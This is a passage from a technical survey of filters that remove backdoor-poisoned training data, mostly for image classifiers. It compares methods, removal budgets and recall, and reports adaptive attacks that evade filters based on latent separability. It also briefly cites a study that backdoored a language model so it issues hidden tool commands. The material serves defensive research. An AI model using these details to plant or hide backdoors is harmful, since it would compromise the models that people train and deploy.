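With 2,000 reference images, confusion training had its lowest recall in two tests meant to break its central assumption, that a network can still fit the backdoor after losing the ordinary associations. In one, the trigger shifts every class to the next, so the network has to recognise a plane before it can give the label that follows "plane". In the other, the trigger is a rotation, which adds no foreign pattern for the network to learn. Confusion training missed about a seventh of the poison in the first test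 and a sixth in the second, but too little remained for a strong attack.

Recall also fell for four attacks at a poison rate of 0.1%, where at most 10% of the last round's training set can be poisoned. For one attack, it fell at high poison rates too. Qi and colleagues varied the poison rate, the network and the reference set, but not the number of rounds, so their results do not show how much of the recall comes from repeating the rounds.

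### Isolating poison without clean images

*CBPF* (Xia, Hong and Wang, 2024), a later method, does not use the reference set. It trains a network for about five epochs and measures the gap between the network's two highest outputs for each image. It treats the 3% of CIFAR-10 images with the largest gap as poisoned and the 1% with the smallest gap as clean. It then stamps its own trigger on both groups and labels them as two new classes, an eleventh and a twelfth.

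A network trained on the altered dataset should learn to put images with the defender's trigger in one new class if they also contain the attacker's trigger, and in the other new class if they don't. The defender then stamps their own trigger on every image and sorts the dataset by the class the network predicts.

Xia and colleagues report an average filtering success rate of 99.91% over six attacks on CIFAR-10. Their poisoning rates were high, at 10% for mislabelled attacks and 7% for clean-label ones. Poisoning 10% of the whole training set gives 5,000 poisoned images, more than enough to fill the first "poisoned" group of 1,500. At 1% there are only 500, so at least two thirds of that group would be clean. The method also relies on the network learning the trigger within a few epochs, which does not always happen when poison is scarce.

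### Growing a trusted core

The opposite approach grows a clean set instead of trying to find every poisoned sample. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this as maintaining two pools: a clean pool, whose labels the network uses, and a polluted pool that contains everything else. The clean pool can leave out many good samples as long as it contains very little poison.

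**Decoupled training.** *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) builds its initial clean set without any images known to be clean. The method first trains the feature extractor without labels, teaching it to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image. It then freezes the extractor and fits the last layer to all the given labels for ten epochs. Mislabelled poison tends to keep a high loss under this training.

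The half of the dataset with the lowest loss enters the core. The other half stays in training without its labels, and the network learns from its own predictions for those images. Training lasts 190 epochs on CIFAR-10, and after each one the method ranks all the samples again and chooses a new core. This process produces a finished network, so there is no separate retraining.

Three of the four attacks on CIFAR-10 poisoned 2,500 images each, and the clean-label attack poisoned 1,250. The first core of 25,000 images contained only 6 to 38 poisoned images per attack. It also left out nearly half of the clean images, so deleting everything outside it would produce a very high false positive rate. Training on the left-out images without their labels kept clean accuracy at about 90–92%, compared with 94–95% without a defence, and attack success was at most 1.7%.

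The label-free start is essential. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with ordinary labelled training and kept the later steps, attack success was at least 98.4% in all four cases. The network had learned the trigger before the first selection, so the poisoned images probably had low losses and entered the core.

Later tests showed that decoupled training can fail even though it starts without labels. Gao and colleagues tested it on 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and the attack success rate was at least 99.9% in four. They blame the ten epochs in which the last layer trains on every label, including the poisoned ones. Qi and colleagues tested it against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, and the three most successful attacks had success rates of 89.8%, 89.3% and 49.8%.

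The 89.8% was for the same type of clean-label attack that Huang and colleagues had reduced to below 1%. The difference is unexplained, but clean-label poison should be harder for this method to catch because its labels match its content. Huang and colleagues think their defence worked because the attacker's distortions made the images look like other classes to a network.

**Adaptive splitting.** Gao and colleagues start with ten images per class that the defender knows are clean, then add samples to this clean set in three stages.

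1. For 60 epochs, the core grows by ten images per class every five epochs. The method takes the images with the lowest loss in each class, so that no class dominates while the core is small.
2. For the next 30 epochs, it admits the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class. It no longer has to fill a quota from the target class, where the poison is.
3. For the last 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, it also looks for clean images that are hard to learn. Their loss is as high as that of the poison, so the method makes a temporary copy of the network and trains the copy's last three layers on all the suspect data for one epoch. It then computes

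$$\Delta_i = \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta'),$$

where $\theta$ is the network and $\theta'$ the copy. The copy learns the trigger quickly, so $\Delta_i$ is large for poisoned images. Hard clean images improve little, and the method admits the samples with the smallest $\Delta_i$.

The third stage helps separate poisoned samples from difficult clean ones, which can have similar losses at one point in training but respond differently to a little more training. Without this stage, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 80%. As in decoupled training, the method removes the labels from samples outside the core but still trains on them. It chooses the core again at every epoch.

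Gao and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set, or 25% of the target class for the clean-label attack. With their defense, the six attacks succeeded on average 1.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, 0.1% on GTSRB and 0.3% on a subset of ImageNet. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 93.3%, less than one percentage point below an undefended network's.

The method tolerates only a few poisoned images in the starting set. With three among the 100 starting images, attack success stayed at or below 4.1% in all four attacks tested. With four, it rose to 99.9% for a blended pattern and 98.9% for a clean-label attack, while the other two attacks still failed. Growing the core too fast in the first stage also let in many poisoned images and made the defence fail.

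A defender without clean images from the same source may still be able to use the method. When Gao and colleagues used 100 clean ImageNet images as the starting set for CIFAR-10, with some extra training at the beginning, the attack success rate was at most 3.5%.

### Sorting the data by what it teaches

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) proposes a defense that requires neither images known to be clean nor label-free training. It assumes that training on images marked with a trigger does not help a network classify ordinary images, and vice versa. If so, a network trained on a sample of a group should classify that group less accurately when it contains both kinds of image than when it contains only one.

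To make this precise, let $\epsilon(S \mid T)$ be the average error on $S$ of a model trained on a random fraction of $S$ and $T$ combined, and let $\epsilon(S)$ be the same quantity when $T$ is empty. $T$ is incompatible with $S$ if adding it does not help, so that $\epsilon(S) \le \epsilon(S \mid T)$. For a mixed set $S = U \cup V$ with $U$ clean, $V$ poisoned and the two incompatible,

$$|S|\,\epsilon(S) = |U|\,\epsilon(U \mid V) + |V|\,\epsilon(V \mid U) \;\ge\; |U|\,\epsilon(U) + |V|\,\epsilon(V).$$

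The error of a mixed set is therefore at least the weighted average of the errors of its clean and poisoned parts, so at least one part has an error no higher than the mixture's. Because that part is also smaller, the smallest set that achieves the lowest possible error must be all clean or all poisoned.

Searching every subset is impossible, so the practical method starts with a large subset and shrinks it in steps. On CIFAR-10, it trains a network on a random quarter of the data and keeps the 18,750 images with the lowest loss. It trains further on a quarter of those, re-ranks the data and keeps 12,500, then 6,250. It sets this subset aside and starts again on the remaining images until it has eight subsets. The whole procedure is run three times, producing 24 subsets.

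The defender still has to decide which subsets to trust. In the theoretical version, a model trained on each subset votes on the others, with larger subsets carrying more weight. This identifies the poison if every subset is pure and most of the data are clean. In the experiments, 24 models vote on individual images instead. The defender keeps an image if the models' most common prediction matches its label, or if its loss is in the lower half of its class. A final round of training recovers some of the clean images that the vote rejected, and the defender discards the other rejected images.

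Jin and colleagues counted a defence as successful if adding the trigger changed the model's answer from correct to the attacker's label on fewer than 1% of test images. Their method succeeded in 134 of 165 scenarios. It did worse as the amount of poison grew, with 50 successes out of 55 when the number of poisoned images was 5% of the size of a class, 48 at 10% and 36 at 20%. In attacks on every class at once, these percentages applied to each class. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about two points lower than after training on clean data.

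In one scenario, the method went from nearly complete success to nearly complete failure when the number of poisoned images doubled. With 500 marked bird images labelled as dogs, 47 stayed in the cleaned dataset and the attack worked on 0.6% of images. With 1,000 such images, 981 stayed and the attack worked on 74.4%.

The voting step in Jin and colleagues' method may explain the jump. This trigger was unusually easy to learn. With no defence, it succeeded on 81.7% of images when only 250 were poisoned. If the poisoned birds were spread evenly over eight subsets, each subset would hold about 63 when there were 500 in total and 125 when there were 1,000. Hayase and colleagues found that a one-pixel attack starts to work at around 64 images. Once most of the voting models have learned the trigger, they will vote to keep the marked birds. The poison was only 2% of the dataset, so a large clean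 majority does not guarantee a correct vote.

### What another round adds

The case for repetition looks overwhelming if rounds are independent. Suppose each one removes 80% of the remaining poison and 3% of the remaining clean data. After five rounds, the shares left are

$$0.2^5 \approx 0.03\% \text{ of the poison}, \qquad 0.97^5 \approx 86\% \text{ of the clean data}.$$

Of 5,000 poisoned images, one or two would survive, compared with 1,000 after a single round.

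This calculation assumes that each survivor is as easy to catch in the next round as the average poisoned sample was in the first. But the survivors are the samples that the filter has just missed. Let $m_i$ be the chance that a round misses poisoned sample $i$, and suppose for now that it stays the same. The expected share left after $T$ rounds is

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} m_i^T \;\ge\; \left(\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} m_i\right)^{T},$$

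with equality for $T > 1$ only if every sample is equally hard to catch. The table gives three cases with the same first-round recall of 80%.

| Type of poison | Poison left after one round | Poison left after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Every sample has a 20% chance of escaping each round | 20% | 0.03% |
| A tenth always escapes; the rest have a one-in-nine chance | 20% | 10% |
| A fifth always escapes; the filter always catches the rest | 20% | 20% |

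In the third case, the last four rounds remove no poison but discard 11% of the original clean data. First-round recall alone is not enough to distinguish the three cases.

In practice, retraining changes the $m_i$, for better or worse. If $x_t$ is the share of poison in the data that trains the scoring model in round $t$, the process follows some rule

$$x_{t+1} = g(x_t).$$

The next model trains on cleaner data than the last when $g(x_t) < x_t$ and on dirtier data when $g(x_t) > x_t$. If $g(x_t) - x_t$ changes sign at some threshold, a small difference at the start decides whether the same procedure removes the poison or accumulates it.

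The jump from three to four poisoned starting images in adaptive splitting looks like such a threshold. Iterative trimmed loss minimization had a similar threshold between 30% and 40% contamination in the test with digits and clothing. These experiments do not measure $g$, and the thresholds will differ between attacks.

In confusion training, later rounds work better with *more* poison in the training set, so an early error means losing poisoned images rather than letting them in. Ranking the whole original dataset in every round offers some protection, because a poisoned image that dropped out can return. Survival rates do not multiply across rounds in this design, because only the last network is used to choose what to delete. Earlier rounds matter through their effect on that network.

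Incompatibility clustering also uses 24 votes to keep one bad selection from deciding the outcome. But all the models learn from the same suspect data, so they can make the same mistake, as happened with the marked birds.

### Cost, starting conditions and stopping rules

Iteration does not have to multiply the cost by the number of rounds. Confusion training uses smaller and smaller training sets, so its six ordinary training runs cost about as much as

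$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac15 + \tfrac1{25} + \tfrac1{50} + \tfrac1{100} = 1.77$$

runs on the full data. The steps with wrong labels add a little more. Qi and colleagues timed it against the spectral filter on the same graphics card, and Gao and colleagues timed the two methods that grow a core.

| Method | Clean images needed for CIFAR-10 | When it stops | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures (one-shot) | none | after one pass | 77 minutes |
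| Confusion training | 2,000 by default | after 6 rounds | 150 minutes |
| Decoupled training | none | after 190 epochs of reselection | 12.7 hours |
| Adaptive splitting | 100 | after 120 epochs | 2.8 hours |
| Incompatibility clustering | none | after 24 subsets, a vote and 100 more epochs | no figure |

The first two times exclude training the final model, while the times for decoupled training and adaptive splitting include it. Decoupled training spends most of its time learning without labels, which took 8.3 of the 12.7 hours. On the ImageNet subset, it took 62 hours in total, compared with 7.5 for adaptive splitting. For incompatibility clustering, the 24 voting models alone process as many images as 120 epochs on the full dataset, more than the 100 epochs Jin and colleagues used for the final model.

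A filter's extra computation matters less when the final model is much larger than the one used for filtering. Qi and colleagues cleaned ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-18, then trained a vision transformer with more than ten times as many parameters. The transformer reached over 80% clean accuracy, and none of the three attacks succeeded.

Decoupled training needs no clean images but takes many hours of computation. Adaptive splitting saves most of that time, but a handful of bad starting images can defeat it. Confusion training removes samples outright, so the defender can train any model on the remaining data, but it works best with a much larger reference set.

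All four iterative methods stop on a schedule fixed in advance. The filters from robust statistics stop when the remaining data no longer vary more than clean data should, but these four methods have no comparable test for remaining poison. Adding rounds until the selection stops changing would not show whether it contains poison, because the process can also settle on the wrong samples. Accuracy on clean images does not show this either.

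## How much to remove and how much poison can remain

A filter's scores only rank samples by how suspicious they look. The defender still has to decide how many to remove, usually without knowing how many are poisoned or whether any are. The backdoor still works if too few are removed, while removing too many discards good data, sometimes mostly from one part of the dataset.

### Four ways to set the cut

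The simplest rule is a fixed budget based on the defender's guess, $\hat k$, of the number of poisoned samples. The spectral filter, for example, removes $1.5\hat k$ samples from each class. If the guess is too low, poisoned samples remain even with a perfect ranking, because removing $B$ samples from the target class leaves at least $k - B$ of the $k$ poisoned ones. If the guess is too high, the filter removes more clean samples than necessary, and if there is no poison, everything it removes is clean. A variant fixes the false positive rate instead, so the filter discards about the same share of any clean dataset.

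With a statistical test for each class, the defender doesn't have to guess how much data to remove. SCAn and SCR filter only the classes that look abnormal, so they can leave clean data alone. The defender must still set the threshold for calling a class abnormal. If it is too low, the filter removes samples from clean classes, and if it is too high, all the poison can remain. *PiDAn* (2022) computes an anomaly index for each class, and the index exceeded its threshold in every test with more than 10% poison (apparently as a share of the target class). At 5%, the poison could escape detection, although attack success also fell, to 65% on ImageNet pictures and 80% on road signs.

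The defender can also sort the scores and cut at the widest gap. This works when clean and poisoned scores form two separate groups, but not when the groups overlap, because no gap then separates them. Clean scores also have gaps, often among a few extreme samples, so the rule may remove only those samples.

Confusion training removes samples whose labels match the scoring model's predictions, so the number removed can rise and fall with the amount of poison. Some clean labels also match by chance, so Qi and colleagues filter a class only if modeling it as two groups rather than one at least doubles the average likelihood per sample.

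### What filters remove from clean data

Qi and colleagues ran eight filters on unpoisoned data and retrained a network on the remaining data. This report has not yet described three of these filters. STRIP looks for samples whose predictions stay unusually certain when the image is disturbed, SentiNet looks for small regions that dominate the network's decision, and the frequency filter looks for artefacts in an image's frequency components.

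| Filter | How it sets the cut | Removed, CIFAR-10 | Removed, GTSRB | Accuracy lost, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy lost, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | $1.5\hat k$ from every class, at most half the class | 15.0% | 39.1% | 2.8 points | 2.2 points |
| STRIP | fixed false positive rate of 10% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| SPECTRE | $1.5\hat k$ from half of the classes, at most half of each | 7.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
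| SentiNet | fixed false positive rate of 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Activation clustering | any cluster under 35% of its class | 3.5% | 7.1% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| SCAn | test per class | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Confusion training | prediction rule and test per class | 2.2% | 3.3% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Frequency | classifier trained in advance | 0.8% | 34.4% | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The spectral filter's high figures come from applying the budget to every class. Removing 15.0% of CIFAR-10 means removing 750 images from each class, which is the budget for a defender who expects 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the training set. With $C$ equal classes and an expected poison rate $\rho$ (as a share of the whole set), the share of clean data lost is

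$$1.5\,C\rho, \quad \text{up to the cap of } 50\%.$$

SPECTRE filters only half of the classes, and it removed exactly half as much of CIFAR-10.

The loss grows with the number of classes. On GTSRB, a defender who expects 1% poison would remove about 590 images from each of the 43 classes, but the average class has only about 910 images, so it reaches the cap and loses half of them. Only classes with more than about 1,180 images lose less than half, which brings the total loss to about 39%. On ImageNet-1K, with about 1,300 images per class, the cap would apply once the defender expected more than about 430 poisoned images, or 0.03% of the training set.

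A filter can still remove many clean images when the true amount of poison is known. Qi and colleagues tested the spectral filter on CIFAR-10 against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. They based the number of images to remove on the actual number of poisoned images, 2,500. The filter caught 87% of the poisoned images but also removed 48% of the clean ones.

A filtering cutoff that works on one dataset can fail badly on another. When Qi and colleagues ran the frequency filter with the ready-made classifier its developers supplied, it removed almost nothing from CIFAR-10 and a third of GTSRB.

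False positive rates measured on poisoned data can also underestimate how much a filter removes from unpoisoned data. Confusion training removed 3.3% of unpoisoned GTSRB but none of the clean images when the data contained *BadNets* poison. This may be because a network with no trigger to learn fits the easiest clean images instead. On larger unpoisoned datasets, confusion training removed 0.1% of ImageNet-1K and 4.0% of the Ember malware set, or about 24,000 of Ember's 600,000 files.

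Some newer defences do better on clean datasets. Yang and colleagues found that SCR removed nothing from unpoisoned CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet because it flagged no class. HARVEY, a defence by Zhao and Wressnegger that first trains a model to learn the backdoor, lowered accuracy on clean datasets by 0.1 to 1.3 points. But in one of Yang and colleagues' tests with poisoned data, AGPD, another newer filter, removed 33% of the clean images.

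### How much recall is enough

Suppose an attacker plants $k$ poisoned samples, and the attack fails if fewer than $m$ of them stay in the training set. A filter with recall $r$ leaves $(1-r)k$ samples, so the defender needs

$$(1-r)\,k < m, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r > 1 - \frac{m}{k}.$$

With $m = 50$, the filter's recall must exceed 90% if the attacker plants 500 poisoned samples and 99% if the attacker plants 5,000. However, larger amounts of poison are often easier to find.

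The value of $m$ varies widely between attacks, as Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments illustrate. The Adap-Patch attack is designed to keep poisoned representations from standing out.

| Attack | Poisoned images planted | Filter | Recall | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 150 | Spectral signatures | 91.8% | 12 | 7.3% |
| Blend | 150 | Frequency | 90.7% | 14 | 33.7% |
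| Adap-Patch | 150 | SPECTRE | 77.8% | 33 | 1.1% |
| Adap-Patch | 150 | Frequency | 65.3% | 52 | 98.5% |
| WaNet | 2,500 | Spectral signatures | 87.2% | 320 | 3.6% |

For Adap-Patch, $m$ seems to lie between 33 and 52. WaNet failed with 320 images left, while Blend still worked a third of the time with 14. A defender who assumed $m = 50$ would therefore be much too cautious about WaNet and not cautious enough about Blend. These limits are approximate because the results are averages over three runs and the filters removed different clean images.

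The two Blend rows suggest that it also matters which poisoned samples survive, though chance could explain the difference. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives more direct evidence by counting how often a network forgets a poisoned sample, meaning that it learns the sample and later gets it wrong again. Removing the most frequently forgotten samples sharply weakened the attack, but removing up to 60% of the poisoned samples, starting with the least forgotten, made almost no difference. A filter that removes the lowest-loss samples first may therefore catch the poisoned samples that contribute least to the attack.

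The defender also has to decide what attack success rate counts as harmless. *RPP* (2026) considers defence unnecessary once the rate drops below 50%. That threshold is hard to accept if the attacker can try again, because four independent attempts with a 50% chance each give a 94% chance of at least one success. A stricter threshold lowers $m$ and raises the required recall.

A defender therefore has to measure $m$ by planting a known trigger in clean data, retraining with different amounts of poison and testing the result. Each amount needs several runs because, near the threshold, a single failed attack could just be luck. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on a language model, using poison meant to make it issue hidden commands to software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked at least 90% of the time, and such backdoors became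 common only from about 1,000. The number of examples affected whether the backdoor took hold, but not how strong it was once it did. The measured value of $m$ holds only for the trigger, model and dataset tested.

Unlearning does not require high recall because a sample of the poison is enough. Ying and Wu (2023), in *DLP*, select the images that a partly trained network classifies most confidently, make the network unlearn them, and then continue training with most of the labels removed. With 5,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, selecting 500 images reduced attack success to 0.2%, even though they could include at most a tenth of the poison. Selecting only 50 left attack success at 34%, or at 79% when half of the training set was poisoned. Selecting 5,000 instead of 500 brought no clear benefit.

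### Several budgets in one experiment

Huang and colleagues compared the spectral filter with the loss ranking from decoupled training at four budgets. The table shows how many poisoned images each method would remove from the target class in CIFAR-10, calculated from the paper's percentages. The first three attacks each planted 2,500 poisoned images, and the clean-label attack planted 1,250.

| Attack | Ranking | 375 removed | 750 removed | 1,500 removed | 2,250 removed |
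|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | Spectral | 359 | 699 | 1,314 | 1,816 |
| *BadNets* | Loss | 375 | 732 | 1,363 | 1,577 |
| Blend | Spectral | 3 | 79 | 433 | 794 |
| Blend | Loss | 367 | 710 | 1,309 | 1,691 |
| WaNet | Spectral | 0 | 0 | 15 | 167 |
| WaNet | Loss | 375 | 750 | 1,492 | 2,193 |
| Clean-label | Spectral | 9 | 33 | 135 | 310 |
| Clean-label | Loss | 163 | 278 | 517 | 732 |

For the first three attacks, every budget was smaller than the number of poisoned images. Even a perfect ranking would have left 250 of them in the data at the largest budget. The spectral filter ranked the images well for *BadNets*, but these tests could not show whether it would have stopped that attack with a suitable budget.

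The spectral filter's ranking failed against WaNet and the clean-label attack. Poison made up about a third of the target class for WaNet and a quarter for the clean-label attack, so removing samples at random would have caught more of it than the filter did. Removing more samples would have helped only by discarding most of the class.

Huang and colleagues then retrained networks on data filtered by either activation clustering or spectral filtering at two of these budgets. The spectral filter removed 750 or 1,500 images from every class, for a total of 7,500 or 15,000.

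| Attack | Spectral, 7,500 removed: accuracy, attack success | Spectral, 15,000 removed: accuracy, attack success | Clustering: images removed | Clustering: accuracy, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 93.0%, 100% | 93.3%, 100% | 7,500 | 85.9%, 0% |
| Blend | 92.8%, 99.1% | 92.6%, 99.2% | 12,214 | 77.2%, 0% |
| WaNet | 92.7%, 98.1% | 91.9%, 99.0% | 4,454 | 84.6%, 99.0% |
| Clean-label | 92.9%, 99.8% | 92.9%, 99.9% | 10,002 | 76.0%, 99.8% |

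Doubling the spectral budget barely changed either measure. After the filter removed 15,000 images, 1,186 of the 2,500 *BadNets* images remained, far more than the attack needed.

Clustering's apparent trade of accuracy for safety against *BadNets* probably came from deleting the entire target class. It removed 7,500 images, exactly the size of that class, which had 5,000 images of its own and 2,500 poisoned ones from other classes. Accuracy fell by nine points, about the drop expected from losing one class in ten. If clustering did delete the whole class, attack success had to be zero, because a network trained without a label cannot learn to assign it. In the clean-label test, clustering removed about two classes' worth of clean images and none of the poison.

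The comparison also shows that the number of discarded images does not reliably predict how much accuracy falls. Removing 15,000 images evenly across the classes lowered accuracy by about two points, while removing 4,454 in the WaNet test lowered it by almost ten. The results were similar but less extreme on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, where activation clustering removed a third as many images as STRIP but lowered accuracy by nearly twice as much.

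### When poison is very rare

Most of these tests use poison rates between 0.3% and 10% of the training set. In a large dataset, the rate could be much lower, since some attacks need a roughly fixed number of samples however much clean data surrounds them. Suppose that 250 of 10 million items are poisoned, and a filter has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. It removes

$$0.99 \times 250 \approx 248 \text{ poisoned items}, \qquad 0.01 \times 9{,}999{,}750 \approx 100{,}000 \text{ clean items}.$$

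This may be a perfectly good defence, since it leaves two or three poisoned items and keeps 99% of the clean data. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) argues for accepting such losses of clean data because missing a poisoned image can do far more harm than discarding a few clean ones.

The same filter is very weak at finding poison, because only about one in 400 of the items it removes is poisoned. Checking all the removed items by hand, at thirty seconds each, would take more than 800 hours. The number of removals would not reveal an attack either, because a clean dataset of this size would lose about 100,000 items, give or take 300 by chance if errors are independent, and poisoning would add only about 250.

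This problem is hard to see at the poison rates used in benchmarks. If 5% of the 10 million items were poisoned, about 84% of the items the same filter removed would be poisoned. For even half of the removed items to be poisoned when there are only 250 poisoned items, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.0025%. That rate is hard even to measure, because the filter would wrongly flag only about one in 50,000 clean images.

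### Who loses data

A filter with an overall false positive rate of 1% can remove more than 1% of some kinds of clean data, because filters flag unusual samples and legitimate but rare ones are unusual too. The spectral filter's fixed budget adds to this problem on GTSRB, where the smaller classes lose half of their images and the largest lose a much smaller share.

Clean samples that are ordinary within their own source can look suspicious in a mixed dataset. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for images with captions, removed 5.0% of the images from clean CC3M, a collection taken from the web, when it filtered that data alone. On a clean dataset that combined several sources in equal amounts, it removed 41.4% of the CC3M images and 5.7% of those from COCO.

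Requiring several warning signs does not necessarily protect such samples. *TraceGuard* combines six features, and it removed 43.5% of the clean CC3M samples that ranked in the top tenth on at least three of those features.

Overall accuracy is unlikely to reveal that a filter has removed a small subgroup of clean samples. If the subgroup makes up 0.5% of the data, removing all of it adds only half a percentage point to the false positive rate. If it also makes up 0.5% of the test set, misclassifying all of it lowers accuracy by at most half a point. To detect the loss, the defender has to measure removals and accuracy separately for each class, source and known subgroup, preferably on data known to be clean.

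If a filter removes a large share of one small group from suspect data, the group may be poisoned or just unusual. A few hundred similar images that are labeled "bird" but differ from the rest of that class could be a rare breed or planes with a trigger added. Someone has to look at them, and even that may not be enough to tell if the poison is clean-label.

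## When poisoned samples do not stand out

Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE all assume that the poisoned and clean samples of the target class form distinct groups in a trained network's representations, a property called latent separability. An attacker who knows this can try to violate the assumption. It can also fail when the attacker doesn't try, because separability depends on the network and the dataset as well as on the poison.

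### Why poison usually separates

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, give two reasons why poisoned samples separate from clean ones in a network's latent space. First, for the network to label a plane as a bird, the trigger has to outweigh everything in the picture that shows a plane. The network therefore tends to learn a very strong signal for the trigger, which only poisoned samples carry. Second, if the trigger alone predicts the label, the network can ignore the rest of the picture. It then learns to recognise birds and to recognise the trigger as unrelated tasks, and nothing pushes it to represent them alike.

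Both explanations require the trigger alone to be enough to predict the label. An attacker can arrange the poisoned data so that the network must combine the trigger with ordinary features of the image. The trigger's signal then dominates the representation of a poisoned image less, and more of the image's ordinary content remains. Earlier attackers had made poisoned and clean samples harder to separate by controlling the victim's training. Qi and colleagues tested whether an attacker who controls only the data could do the same.

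### Six earlier attacks and two adaptive ones

The experiments poisoned CIFAR-10 with 150 images, which is 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class. They used six existing attacks and two new adaptive attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. The scoring model was ResNet-20, a small image network, and the results are averages over three runs.

To measure separation, they used the silhouette score. For one sample, let $a$ be its average distance to the other samples in its own group (clean or poisoned) and $b$ its average distance to the samples in the other group. The score is

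$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

averaged over the samples. It can range from −1 to 1. A score of 0.47 means, roughly, that samples are about half as far from their own group as from the other, while at 0.1 they are only a tenth closer to their own. A defender cannot compute this score because it requires knowing which samples are poisoned.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Recall of SPECTRE | Attack success, before → after filtering |
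|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* (patch) | 0.47 | 100% | 99.9% → 0.8% |
| Dynamic (trigger differs for each image) | 0.44 | 99.8% | 97.5% → 7.7% |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 0.40 | 100% | 93.6% → 1.6% |
| ISSBA (invisible trigger, differs for each image) | 0.39 | 100% | 95.3% → 1.0% |
| TaCT (works on one source class) | 0.29 | 100% | 96.5% → 1.7% |
| Blend (faint pattern over the whole image) | 0.26 | 96.4% | 89.0% → 5.7% |
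| Adap-Blend | 0.11 | 6.9% | 76.5% → 69.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 0.09 | 0% | 97.5% → 94.8% |

SPECTRE, the strongest of the four filters, removed nearly all the poison from the six earlier attacks but almost none from the two adaptive ones. Against the adaptive attacks, the spectral filter removed 13.3% and 10.0% of the poison, and activation clustering and SCAn removed none.

The adaptive attacks also altered some images not included in the count of 150, which could make the comparison unfair. Qi and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier attacks with 300 poisoned images in total. SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7% of them.

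SPECTRE's 0% in the last row may be partly due to filtering the wrong class. In this study, it picked the one class that looked most suspicious and removed 225 images from it. Removing 225 images at random from the target class would have caught six or seven of the poisoned ones in each run. SPECTRE caught none in three runs, so it probably picked the wrong class every time. The attack defeated the whole procedure, but the result does not show how well SPECTRE would have ranked the images if it had been given the target class.

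The weaker filters also missed some of the earlier attacks. Activation clustering and SCAn removed none of the Blend poison, and activation clustering removed none of the ISSBA poison even though ISSBA's silhouette score was 0.39. Some filters that rely on a visible gap between clean and poisoned samples can therefore fail even when the gap exists.

### What the disguise costs

Adap-Blend succeeded on 76.5% of triggered images, compared with 89.0% for ordinary Blend. Qi and colleagues could adjust how strongly the attack reduced the separation between poisoned and clean samples. From the weakest to the strongest setting, SPECTRE's recall fell from 67.3% to zero, but attack success without any defence also fell, from 89.0% to 56.5%. Adap-Patch lost much less attack success, so this trade-off varies by trigger.

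The attacker also has to use the right number of poisoned images. With 50, Adap-Blend succeeded only 18.1% of the time. With nearly 1,000, both attacks became much easier to detect, because the network learned a strong signal for the trigger from so many examples despite the disguise. Using few poisoned images does not hide an ordinary attack. SPECTRE removed 84% of the Blend poison when there were only 50 poisoned images.

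Even at 150 images, the poisoned and clean representations did not mix completely. Qi and colleagues used the true labels to fit the straight boundary that best separated the two groups. The groups lay much closer together than in ordinary attacks, but their distances from the boundary still differed. Some of that difference may come from fitting the boundary to the same points it was meant to separate. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could make the groups indistinguishable.

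Some other defences still weakened the attacks that evaded these four filters. Neural Cleanse reduced Adap-Patch's success rate to 2.2%, but left Adap-Blend's at 72.4%. Neural attention distillation, which repairs a finished model with clean images, reduced Adap-Patch's to 19.5% and Adap-Blend's to 9.5%, but also lowered clean accuracy by about ten points. Anti-Backdoor Learning did worse than either, because none of the 500 images it isolated for their low loss were poisoned.

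### The same poison in another network or dataset

In their paper on confusion training, Qi and colleagues ran the same two adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, ResNet-18. It has 11.2 million parameters, compared with 270,000 for their version of ResNet-20. This time SPECTRE removed 77.8% of the Adap-Patch poison and 90.2% of the Adap-Blend poison, and attack success after retraining fell to 1.1% and 3.9%. A plot of the Adap-Blend representations shows a much clearer gap between poisoned and clean samples in the larger network.

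SPECTRE's false positive rate also rose from 0.5% to 2.0%, as one would expect if it removed 225 images from each of five classes instead of one. Filtering half of the classes gives SPECTRE a much better chance of including the right one, so the higher recall may come from the change of network, the wider search or both.

A larger network is not a reliable remedy. When Qi and colleagues repeated their separability tests with VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2, whose representations are 8 and 20 times as long as ResNet-20's, SPECTRE removed none of the poison from either adaptive attack. The spectral filter, which removes images from every class, caught 59.3% and 53.3% of the poison from the two attacks with VGG-16, but only about 3% with MobileNet-V2. Much of the poison therefore did stand out in VGG-16, and SPECTRE probably missed it because it chose the wrong class.

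SCAn shows the opposite effect of network size. Against TaCT on CIFAR-10, it removed all the poison with ResNet-20 and none with ResNet-18. Both results are averages over three runs, so a single unlucky run cannot explain the difference.

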